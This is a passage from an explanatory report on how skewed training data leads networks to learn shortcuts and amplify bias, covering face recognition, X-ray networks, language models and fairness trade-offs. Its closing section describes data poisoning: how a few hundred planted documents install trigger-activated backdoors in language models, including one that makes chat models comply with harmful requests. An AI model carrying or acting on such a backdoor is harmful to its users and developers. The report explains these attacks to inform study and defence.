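and answers with the sign of the score. The loss is half the squared difference between the score and $y$.

Both weights start at zero. The first gradient step then raises each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label:

$$\text{average of } y \cdot y = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{average of } y \cdot 2a = 2 \times (0.95 - 0.05) = 1.8$$

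The weights are now in the ratio 1 to 1.8. The step size scales both equally and doesn't change any answer, so we can treat them as 1 and 1.8. When $a$ agrees with $y$, the input scores 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 in the right direction. When it disagrees, the input scores 3.6 − 1 = 2.6 in the wrong direction. The model is therefore right on 95% of inputs but wrong on every input in the minority. It gives the perfectly reliable feature a positive weight, but the shortcut contributes more to the score.

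In this noiseless example, long training removes the shortcut, because only weights of 1 and 0 give a loss of zero. The table shows the weights during training with a step size of 0.1, for inputs whose correct score is +1.

| Steps | Weight on $y$ | Weight on $2a$ | Score if $a$ agrees | Score if $a$ disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.46 | −0.26 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.92 | −0.45 |
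| 30 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

After 5 steps, the model has nearly fitted the majority, but its scores on the minority are worse than after the first step. It does not get the minority right until step 30. The model corrects these errors slowly because, once it has fitted the majority, almost all the remaining error comes from 5% of the examples.

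### Why the shortcut usually survives

Real core features are noisy, since a bird may be small, blurred or half hidden by reeds. Suppose we add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the core feature in the example. Its sign now gives the right label only 84% of the time, while the shortcut is still right 95% of the time. Even with unlimited data and training, the weights that minimise the loss are about 0.16 for the core feature and 0.38 for the shortcut, and the model gets more than 99.9% of the minority wrong. The average minority score turns negative once the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.46, even though the core feature alone would still be right 98.5% of the time, more often than the shortcut.

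*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear models trained on data whose labels depend only on the core features, plus random error. With enough examples and no penalty on large weights, such a model learns no shortcut on average. But developers often penalize the sum of the squared weights to reduce overfitting, and this causes the model to learn the shortcut.

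In the two-feature example, a feature of size 2 needs half the weight of a feature of size 1 to produce the same score, so a penalty on weights favours the larger feature. If we add 0.3 times the sum of the squared weights to the mean squared error, the noiseless model gets the whole minority wrong, however long it trains. As the penalty grows, the weights approach the ratio of 1 to 1.8 that they had after the first step.

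Bombari and Mondelli also proved, for bell-curve data with enough examples and uncorrelated core features, that the penalty that gives the lowest test loss leaves the model relying on the shortcut. A developer who tunes the penalty for average performance will therefore get a model that relies partly on the shortcut. This is sensible if the correlation also holds where people use the model, just as a blue background is useful evidence of a boat as long as most boats appear against blue.

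A large network can also memorise the exceptions. With 1,000 training examples, a model that relies on the 95% shortcut has about 50 exceptions to memorise, while one that relies on the noisy core feature has about 160. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) argues that training tends to favour the solution with less to memorise. The network then makes no errors on its training set, so nothing pushes it towards the core feature. However, memorising 50 photographs does not help it classify new photographs of waterbirds on land.

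They tested this on 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of them in the majority. The core feature was much noisier than the shortcut. Large models made no errors on the training data, but on new data they misclassified about 55% of the worst-off group, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When they replaced the shortcut with pure noise, or made the groups equal in size, large models did best.

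The proportions in the training data affect what a network learns even when it doesn't need to memorise anything. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* describes a 2020 experiment with two copies of the same images, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with the opposite feature. Duplicating the matching copies added no information and did not change which classifiers were perfect, but networks trained by gradient descent relied more on the spurious feature.

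Finally, the gradient of the usual classification loss shrinks as the network becomes confident in the right label. Each example's pull on the score is proportional to the probability the network gives the wrong label. With two labels, that probability starts at about 0.5, so 100 examples pull towards the core feature with a total strength of 50. If the network then uses the shortcut to reach 99% confidence in the right label for 95 of them and in the wrong label for the other 5, the total falls to 95 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.99, or about 5.9. If the shortcut fails on only one example in 1,000, the pull falls to about 2% of its original strength.

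### Why simpler patterns come first

Researchers call the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones simplicity bias. The difficulty is to say what makes a pattern simple. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, avoid a strict definition and give each feature a strength, $\beta^s$ for the spurious feature and $\beta^c$ for the core feature. If $\alpha$ is the share of examples in the majority, they prove that the spurious feature grows faster at the start of training exactly when

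$$\beta^s (2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

In the two-feature example, the strengths are the squared sizes, 4 and 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.95, so $2\alpha - 1$ is 0.9. The condition becomes 4 × 0.9 > 1, or 3.6 > 1, the same two numbers that appeared in the score. With these strengths, the shortcut would outweigh the other feature after the first step whenever it agreed with the label more than 62.5% of the time. If both features were equally strong, it never could, because $2\alpha - 1$ cannot exceed 1. In this model, a skew in the data therefore becomes a rule only if the shortcut is also easier to learn.

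When the condition holds, for a period at the start of training, the expected loss on the majority falls below its starting value and the expected loss on the minority rises above its own. The proof assumes a very wide network that behaves almost linearly in its parameters, starting weights distributed symmetrically around zero, and separate parts of the network for the core and spurious features. The simplest version also assumes that every example has the same feature strengths. The result covers only early training and does not predict how long the shortcut lasts.

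The early pattern appears in a real network. Fazla and Hashemi trained ResNet-50 on the bird photographs and tested it on the birds and backgrounds separately. Its scores settled much sooner for the backgrounds than for the birds.

Bombari and Mondelli describe simplicity in a more measurable way. In their theory, a spurious feature is easy to learn when most of its variation lies along a few directions, as it does when many backgrounds are the same blue. When they altered the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs to spread the variation more evenly, the models relied less on the backgrounds.

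*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a core pattern that no linear model can learn. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). The third number equals the label in all but a minority share $\lambda$ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are random. The network can use the third number immediately, but it has to combine the first two because neither predicts the label on its own.

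Their theorem concerns a two-layer network of ReLUs trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary method of taking steps on small random batches. For a large constant $C$, the trained network almost certainly satisfies

$$\text{majority accuracy} \ge 1 - d^{-C} \qquad\qquad \text{minority accuracy} \le d^{-C}$$

As $d$ grows, the network therefore comes to classify all of the majority correctly and all of the minority incorrectly. This happens even with about as much training as would teach it XOR without the shortcut.

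The proof follows the network's weights through training. At first, the weights for both patterns can grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a large head start because the initial push towards XOR is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. Once the network becomes confident on the majority, the gradient shrinks and the XOR weights hardly grow.

The theorem assumes small starting weights, enough units, large batches and fresh examples at every step. Its most restrictive assumption is that $\lambda$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the minority's share must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. Most real datasets have a fixed minority share. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated that case with 100 numbers per input. When the minority was large enough, the network learned XOR after about 500 steps and eventually classified both groups correctly. The shortcut remained, with some units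 specialising in XOR and others in the third number.

They also analysed a simplified network with a single unit, in which XOR catches up at a rate of

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is about 0.28 for a minority of 5% and 0.014 for a minority of 0.1%, so the network would learn XOR about 20 times more slowly with the smaller minority. Even if the shortcut's advantage is temporary in principle, it may outlast training.

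### Shortcuts in language models

Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by post-training it on many separate datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that accidental patterns in these datasets can also become rules the model follows. The paper studies Tülu 3, a language model whose developers published all its post-training data.

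One dataset taught the model to correct mistaken users. About 250 of its questions asked when someone invented a thing they had not invented, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model learned to object to the form of the question, and then denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. To test the cause, Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of these examples. Removing the examples, or adding similar questions with true premises, made the models reject fewer true claims. All the models still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

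Other accidents came from vocabulary and layout. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, with 85% of those uses in a single programming dataset, and the model sometimes answered formally worded questions with unwanted computer code. When the researchers gave 1,500 logic questions the layout of a data-extraction dataset, Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. Another model, Qwen2, was almost unaffected, which suggests that the new layout did not make the questions harder.

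Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, denied that 5 + 8 = 13 and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Its training data is not public, so the researchers could not trace the cause, but the error resembles the one about inventors. These shortcuts are harder to define than a background in a photograph, because the training data shows that a behaviour is sometimes right without showing exactly when.

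### Predictions more skewed than the data

A model's predictions can be more skewed than its training data, which researchers call bias amplification. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) cites a dataset in which the person cooking was twice as likely to be a woman as a man. A model trained on it was five times as likely to predict a woman.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, used a measure that compares how often a class appears among a group's predictions with how often it appears among that group's true labels. For two groups and two classes, it is

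$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{g,\,t} s_{gt}\left[P(\text{model predicts } t \mid g) - P(\text{label is } t \mid g)\right]$$

where $s_{gt}$ is +1 if class $t$ and group $g$ occur together more often than chance would produce, and −1 otherwise. In the two-feature example, 95% of inputs with $a = +1$ have the label +1, but after one step the model predicts +1 for all of them. Each of the four terms contributes 0.05 after its sign, so the amplification is 0.05. A perfect classifier would score 0, since its predictions would be exactly as skewed as the labels.

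Hall and colleagues created groups by inverting the colours of some images. They randomly divided the categories in standard image collections into a positive and a negative class, and controlled what share of each class they inverted. In one experiment, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. Bias amplification was highest early in training, when the network was accurate on images that followed this pattern and very inaccurate on the others. It then declined, with a slight rise near the end.

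They suspected that this happened because inversion is easier to recognise than an object such as a trout. To test this, they swapped the roles, so that the network predicted whether an image was inverted and the object in it determined the group. Early in training, the predictions were then less skewed than the data. In another test, they overlaid a picture that showed the class with a picture that showed the group. Amplification was negative when the group picture was faint and became positive as that picture grew more visible. The two tests are strong evidence that networks amplify bias mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the class, at least for two classes and two artificial groups.

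A model can also amplify a skew without using a shortcut. Leino and colleagues compared how often a model predicts a class with how common that class is, and showed that even the best possible classifier may exaggerate an imbalance. If three quarters of examples belong to one class and the features barely distinguish the two, the most accurate strategy is to guess the common class nearly always, so any correction would reduce accuracy. In one of their examples, this classifier predicts the common class about 99% of the time.

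They also found an avoidable kind of bias, which arises when training data is scarce. Gradient descent then gives too much weight to features that are only weakly related to the label. If most of these features point towards one class, the model predicts that class too often, even if the classes are equally common. In their simulations, this effect shrank as the training set grew.

Subramonian and colleagues use yet another definition of amplification: the gap in error between two groups when one model serves both, divided by the gap when each group has its own model. A ratio above 1 means sharing a model widens the gap. They derived formulas for this ratio in a simplified linear network with bell-curve data, and showed that it can exceed 1 even when the groups are equally large and the data has no spurious features. In their experiments, longer training increased amplification in models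 with more parameters than examples and reduced it in smaller ones. This does not contradict the early peak that Hall and colleagues found, because the two teams measured different things.

None of these measures shows that a model is fair. As Hall and colleagues point out, if an advantaged group received better outcomes in the training data, a model with zero amplification will keep giving that group better outcomes.

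### What model size changes

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues reported that larger models could be less accurate on minority groups in the data. On the celebrity portraits, their smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the group with the highest error, and the largest ones misclassified more than 60%, although average error fell with size. On the bird photographs, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit every training example had at least 42.4%.

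This finding comes from models trained with extra weight on the minority groups, a condition people often leave out. The extra weight stopped small models from ignoring those groups but had little effect on large models that could memorise their examples. With ordinary training, models of every size did badly on the worst-off group.

Later work has not found a simple relationship between a network's size and how much it amplifies a skew. Hall and colleagues found that the smallest and largest networks amplified it more than those in between. They suggest that a small network can use only the easiest features, while a large one has room to learn both the class and the group. Bombari and Mondelli proved that a simplified network with far more parameters than examples behaves like a smaller linear model with a penalty on its weights, even if nobody adds a penalty. That would explain why large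 networks keep shortcuts. But the strength of the effect depends on the network's design, and it almost disappeared in one of their simulations.

Modern language models are much larger than any of these, but they still have the problem. Murray and colleagues found behaviour triggered in the wrong context in all seven models they tested, including leading commercial ones, although they traced the causes only in Tülu 3. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examined reward models, which score other models' answers during training, with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The larger ones were more accurate overall, but models of every size did poorly on some new datasets where their shortcuts stopped working.

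Some evidence suggests that a dataset affects small and large models in similar ways. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compared language models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, trained on the same series of datasets. Changing the dataset generally raised or lowered their losses together, although the small models used 175 times less computation. Developers might therefore be able to detect the effects of a skew in a small model before they train a large one, but the study measured losses on whole tasks and did not test for shortcuts.

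## How large the biases are and what correction removes

Skewed training data can make error rates differ between groups by less than a percentage point or by more than a hundredfold, depending on the system, the groups and the kind of error. The most extensive measurements are of face recognition systems, because NIST regularly tests commercial algorithms on large collections of government photographs.

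### Faces

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) drew wide attention to the problem. It tested how well three commercial programs could identify gender from 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Those programs are long out of date, and guessing gender is a different task from recognising a person.

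A face recognition system gives two photographs a similarity score and treats them as the same person if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive matches two different people, and a false negative fails to match two photographs of one person. In 2019 NIST tested algorithms on 18.27 million images and found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates mostly differed by less than a factor of 3.

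NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false negatives and false positives to different causes. Poor photography, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people, produces many of the false negatives, so better lighting helps. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, when an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from some groups. This can happen if its training data contained few people from those groups. In the presentation *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) adds that some Chinese algorithms produce few false positives on Chinese faces, which fits this explanation.

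Grother also gives figures for one 2023 algorithm with a single threshold for everyone. It wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. If a system compares a face with $N$ others one at a time, and each comparison has a false match rate $r$, the chance of at least one false match is

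$$1 - (1 - r)^N$$

In a search among 500 people of the same group, the risk is about 3% for the Polish men and 99.9% for the older Nigerian women. Few real databases contain only one group, so the actual risk also depends on who is in the database.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test with about 350,000 people in the database. One algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. Part of this gap arose because the database had 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which created more chances of a false match, but dividing by 3.4 still leaves a factor of about 60. Another algorithm's rates on the same photographs were at most 3 times its rate for Eastern European women, so a 200-fold gap is avoidable.

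Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that demographic gaps in face recognition remained in September 2026. But Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the gaps are shrinking among the newest entries for programs that estimate a person's age.

British police use face recognition to search custody photographs for suspects. The UK National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of their software with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images, balanced by sex and ethnicity. The table shows how often the software returned a false match for someone not in the database, and how often it found someone who was.

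| Group | False positives at a threshold of 0.8 | Correct matches at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

The 0.04% figure can represent only one or two searches, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance. Black women had a false positive rate of 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. False positives mostly put people in the database at risk, because the police might wrongly investigate them.

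The software favours different groups depending on the error. It seems to give Asian faces higher scores in general, which produces more correct matches and more false ones. It did worse on both errors for Black people, so changing the threshold for them could reduce one error only by increasing the other.

At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches but found only 91.9% of the people in the database, compared with 99.9% with no threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to keep a setting they knew was biased, because the more accurate one gave them fewer potential suspects.

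The software was also an old version, and its maker told Biometric Update that later versions were much less biased (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The government plans to replace it with a different algorithm. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that the replacement can search accurately at settings with no significant variation between groups. This means that the test did not detect a gap, but a small test can miss one.

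Officers review the matches before acting on them, but people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. Most of those arrested were not white, though police also wrongly jailed a white grandmother in Tennessee for nearly six months.

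### Medical images

Networks can infer a patient's race from a chest X-ray far better than radiologists. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks that diagnose disease use this information as a shortcut. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from Boston to detect three conditions, including an enlarged heart, or to recognise a patient with no findings. They measured underdiagnosis, which means missing a condition or declaring an ill patient healthy.

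With ordinary training, underdiagnosis rates differed by age, race and sex. The gaps between age groups were the largest, at up to 30 percentage points. For an enlarged heart, the miss rates for patients over 80 and under 40 differed by about 20 points. In networks that detect retinal disease in eye photographs, the age gap was even larger, at 43 points, but the gap between the sexes was only 3 points. In skin images, all the gaps were below 2 points.

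Yang and colleagues then froze each network and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from the network's internal features. The more accurate the classifier was, the larger the network's underdiagnosis gap tended to be, with a correlation of 0.82 for age in one task and 0.71 for race in another. This suggests that the networks use the patient's group as a shortcut but does not prove it, since a network can represent a patient's race without using it in the diagnosis.

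### Language models

Researchers can test a language model for bias by changing one detail of a prompt, such as a name, and checking whether the answer changes. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) changed only the dialect and never mentioned race. They gave statements in African American English or standard American English to models including GPT-4 and asked the models to judge the speaker.

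The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they convicted 68.7% of these speakers and 62.1% of other speakers. In hypothetical murder cases, they sentenced 27.7% of speakers of African American English to death, compared with 22.8% of other speakers. Yet when the researchers asked directly about Black people, the models' descriptions were much more favourable. Training on human feedback had improved these descriptions without removing the effect of dialect.

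Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They adapted a psychological test that infers people's associations from how they pair words, and gave it to eight models that mostly reject stereotypes when asked about them. The models still showed widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4, for example, tended to recommend people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical jobs and people with Caucasian names for supervisory ones.

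Studies of hiring and similar decisions disagree about which groups models favour. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found that White-associated names had the advantage in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. *Evaluating and Mitigating Language Model Discrimination in Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) found that Claude 2 favoured women and non-white people but disfavoured older people. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found chat models that favoured Black and female job candidates.

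Differences in study design could explain this. Wilson and Caliskan used search models, which ranked CVs by their similarity to a job description. Tamkin and colleagues asked a chat assistant for a yes-or-no decision about one person, and many of their prompts stated that person's race and gender. Developers train chat assistants to avoid open prejudice, and the assistants may overcorrect when a prompt mentions race. That training would help less when dialect is the only clue to race. Most of the models in these studies are now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to the size or even the direction of the bias in current models.

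### Why deleting the attribute fails

Deleting race or sex from the data leaves the proxies in place, and a simple example shows how much of a bias they can preserve. Suppose a lender approved 80% of qualified applicants from group A and 60% of equally qualified applicants from group B, and that the groups are the same size. The lender deletes the group column but keeps the neighbourhood. Nine tenths of the applicants from the east side belong to group A, and nine tenths of those from the west side belong to group B. The past approval rates for qualified applicants were therefore

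$$\text{east: } 0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 78\% \qquad \text{west: } 0.1 \times 80\% + 0.9 \times 60\% = 62\%$$

A network that learns these rates gives members of group A an average score of 0.9 × 78% + 0.1 × 62% = 76.4%, and members of group B 63.6%. Although the network was never given anyone's group, its scores reproduce 12.8 points of the original 20-point gap. In general, if the proxy indicates the right group for a share $q$ of the people in each group, a share $(2q-1)^2$ of the gap remains. Adding first names and schools might raise $q$ from 90% to 99%, which would preserve 96% of the gap.

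Neither the X-ray networks nor the language models that judged people by dialect had a race column to delete. Deleting such a column also makes bias harder to find, because comparing error rates between groups requires knowing who belongs to each group. Ferrara adds that a model can penalise a group through one feature and favour it through another, so overall approval rates are equal even though the model still treats individuals differently because of their group.

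Sometimes the attribute is medically relevant. Yang and colleagues give the example of sex and breast cancer, where a model should use the attribute to the extent that it really affects the disease.

### Balancing the data and training for the worst group

When developers cannot collect more examples of a rare group, they can count the existing ones more heavily. In the earlier two-feature example, the shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time. Counting each exception 19 times makes agreement and disagreement equally common, so the average product of label and shortcut falls from 1.8 to zero. The first training step then gives the shortcut no weight.

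This can fail when a large network memorises the exceptions. Discarding majority examples until all groups are the same size often works better. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) used this method to raise worst-group accuracy to about 89% on the bird photographs and 86% on the celebrity portraits. Blond men are so rare in the portraits that equalising the four groups means discarding about 96% of the pictures.

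Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is the name that Sagawa and colleagues gave to minimising the worst group's loss, $R_{\text{group}}(\theta)$. Switching abruptly between groups would make training unstable, so they give each group a weight $q_g$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and solve the equivalent problem

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{q}\; \sum_{g} q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss of group $g$. At each step, the program multiplies a group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1, and updates the network on the weighted loss. If two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, then with $\eta = 1$ the weights become 0.27 and 0.73. Real training uses a much smaller $\eta$, so the weights shift gradually towards whichever group is doing worst.

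Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed a method that needs less computation in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They suspected that an ordinary network learns both the core features and the shortcut, and that only its last layer combines them badly. They therefore retrained only the last layer, using a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group.

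The table gives worst-group test accuracy before and after each correction. The two teams trained their own ordinary networks, so the starting points differ.

| Dataset | Ordinary training (Sagawa) | Group DRO, stopped early | Ordinary training (Kirichenko) | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 60.0% | 86.0% | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Celebrity portraits | 41.1% | 88.3% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
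| Sentence pairs | 65.7% | 77.7% | 65.9% | 74.7% |

Both methods recover most of the lost accuracy on the two image datasets and less on the sentence pairs, but they lower average accuracy on the images by about 3 to 4 points. The success of retraining is good evidence that the network had already learned the core features. Retraining would not help a network that had never learned to recognise a waterbird.

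### What these corrections need to know

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, while retraining the last layer needs group labels only for the held-out set. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that most image datasets do not record race or gender, and that where labels exist, they usually come from annotators who guessed from the picture. Only two of the six X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used included race.

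Combining race, sex and age also makes the groups small. Ferrara found that the usual fairness measures often raise false alarms about small groups because the estimates are noisy. Fixed cut-offs also miss real gaps in large groups. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and show when there is too little data to reach a conclusion.

Even good labels describe only the place they come from. In the Boston data, group DRO and a method called DANN both closed the underdiagnosis gaps with little loss of overall performance. DANN trains a network so that a second network cannot infer the patient's group from the first network's features. Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from hospitals in California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

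Overall accuracy transferred well, but fairness often did not. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was negative for 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute tested, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. It was only weakly positive for 3 more. In a separate test, a network trained in California wrongly declared ill men and ill women healthy at practically the same rate there. On the Boston X-rays, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points.

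A developer who can't test at the new hospital can choose the network whose features reveal least about the patient's group. In 42 comparisons, networks chosen this way were fairer elsewhere, on average, than those with the smallest gap in Boston. DANN did best among the training methods. This method of choosing still requires group labels at the original hospital, and each new hospital would still need to test the network on its own patients.

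Developers can tell a language model not to discriminate, which requires no group labels. Tamkin and colleagues greatly reduced the differences between groups in Claude 2's decisions by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal. However, the developer still has to anticipate the kind of bias. Karvonen and Marks also found that similar instructions stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the job.

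### Thresholds and the conflict between fairness criteria

Developers can also change the score needed for a positive result without changing the network. A separate threshold for each group can equalise the miss rates or the false positive rates, but it cannot improve the scores. If two groups' scores are equally informative but one group's are generally higher, as may be the case for White and Asian faces in the police software, separate thresholds could help a great deal. If one group's scores are less informative, lowering its threshold reduces its misses but adds false positives.

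Separate thresholds also require information about each person's group at the time of the decision. NIST notes that face recognition systems usually cannot adjust the threshold to the person in the photograph, so they use one for everyone. Applying different thresholds by race may be illegal in lending or hiring.

Some aims are incompatible even with full knowledge of the groups. Suppose a test for a disease is used on two groups of 1,000 people with different base rates, meaning shares of people who are ill. In both groups, 80% of the people the test flags are ill (its precision), and it misses 20% of those who are ill.

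| | Group with a base rate of 50% | Group with a base rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 500 | 200 |
| Ill people flagged | 400 | 160 |
| All people flagged, at 80% precision | 500 | 200 |
| Healthy people flagged | 100 | 40 |
| All healthy people | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A healthy person in the first group is four times as likely to get a false alarm, although the test is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of ill people. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula, where $p$ is the base rate:

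$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times (1-\text{miss rate})$$

If precision and miss rate are the same in both groups but the base rate $p$ differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the test makes no false positives or finds nobody who is ill. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for calibrated risk scores, where 30% of the people given a 30% risk turn out to be ill. If a score is calibrated in each group, the average score for ill people and the average score for healthy people cannot both be the same across groups, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

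This kind of conflict occurred in practice in the X-ray networks. For the "no findings" task, networks with smaller underdiagnosis gaps between age groups tended to have larger calibration gaps (correlation −0.85).

A developer can still meet a single criterion despite these results. For example, the test could have a miss rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, which satisfies equalised odds. In the second group, it would then flag 160 ill people and 160 healthy ones, so its precision would fall to 50%. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a false alarm does and how people will use the result.

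The results also do not justify every gap. Better prediction reduces the conflict. With a precision of 98% and a miss rate of 2%, the false positive rates in the example would be 2% and 0.5%. A real system may have gaps much larger than the formula requires. The base rates may also be wrong. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, arrest records will show different base rates even when the two groups behave alike.

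## Training data altered on purpose

The skews described so far were accidents, but someone who can write part of the training data can create one deliberately, and the model will learn it in the same way. Poisoning means changing training data on purpose to change how the resulting model behaves. Often the aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in a prompt or a small white patch in the corner of a photograph.

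A backdoored model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so its developer can test it on thousands of ordinary inputs and find nothing wrong. One trigger can also work on every picture, so once the model is in use, the attacker does not have to compute a new adversarial example for each one.

### Why a network learns a rare trigger

To include a trigger in the earlier two-feature example, we can add a third input $b$, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. With the squared loss used there, each training example pushes the weight on $b$ in proportion to

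$$(y - \text{score}) \times b$$

For a clean example, $b$ is 0 and so is the product, so no number of clean examples will reduce this weight. When a background matches the bird in 95% of examples, the other 5% count against relying on it, but no examples count against a trigger that always comes with the attacker's label.

Poisoned examples also keep their influence for longer. Under the usual classification loss, an example has less influence on training as the network becomes more confident in that example's label. Suppose 50 of 10,000 training examples carry the trigger and a wrong label, and the network has so far learned only the ordinary features. If it is 99.9% sure of the correct label on every example, the clean examples have a total influence of 9,950 × 0.001, or about 10, and the poisoned ones have 50 × 0.999, or about 50. The poisoned examples make up half a percent of the data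 but supply about five sixths of the total influence, and the easiest way for the network to reduce their influence is to use the trigger.

A real network has no separate input for the trigger. It has to detect the trigger from words or pixels that may also occur in clean data, so clean examples can interfere to some extent.

### A few hundred documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how many poisoned documents it takes to put a backdoor in a language model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document began with a short piece of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor would write normally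 until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 altered documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made almost no difference. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. At about 1,680 tokens per document, that would mean roughly 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest, so attacks would become less practical as models grew. If the number of documents needed stays near 250, attacks become easier as models grow, because a bigger dataset includes more web pages that a stranger could have edited, and the same few documents are harder to find in it.

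Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for two other behaviours. A half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after the trigger. Two chat models learned to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger when the attacker poisoned the data for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate.

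Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned text had been mixed into the training data. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from early training survives the safety training of a commercial model, and they describe previous evidence on this as inconclusive. Their results show that planting a simple backdoor takes little effort, at least in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it is less clear whether the backdoor would still work in a released product.

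### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

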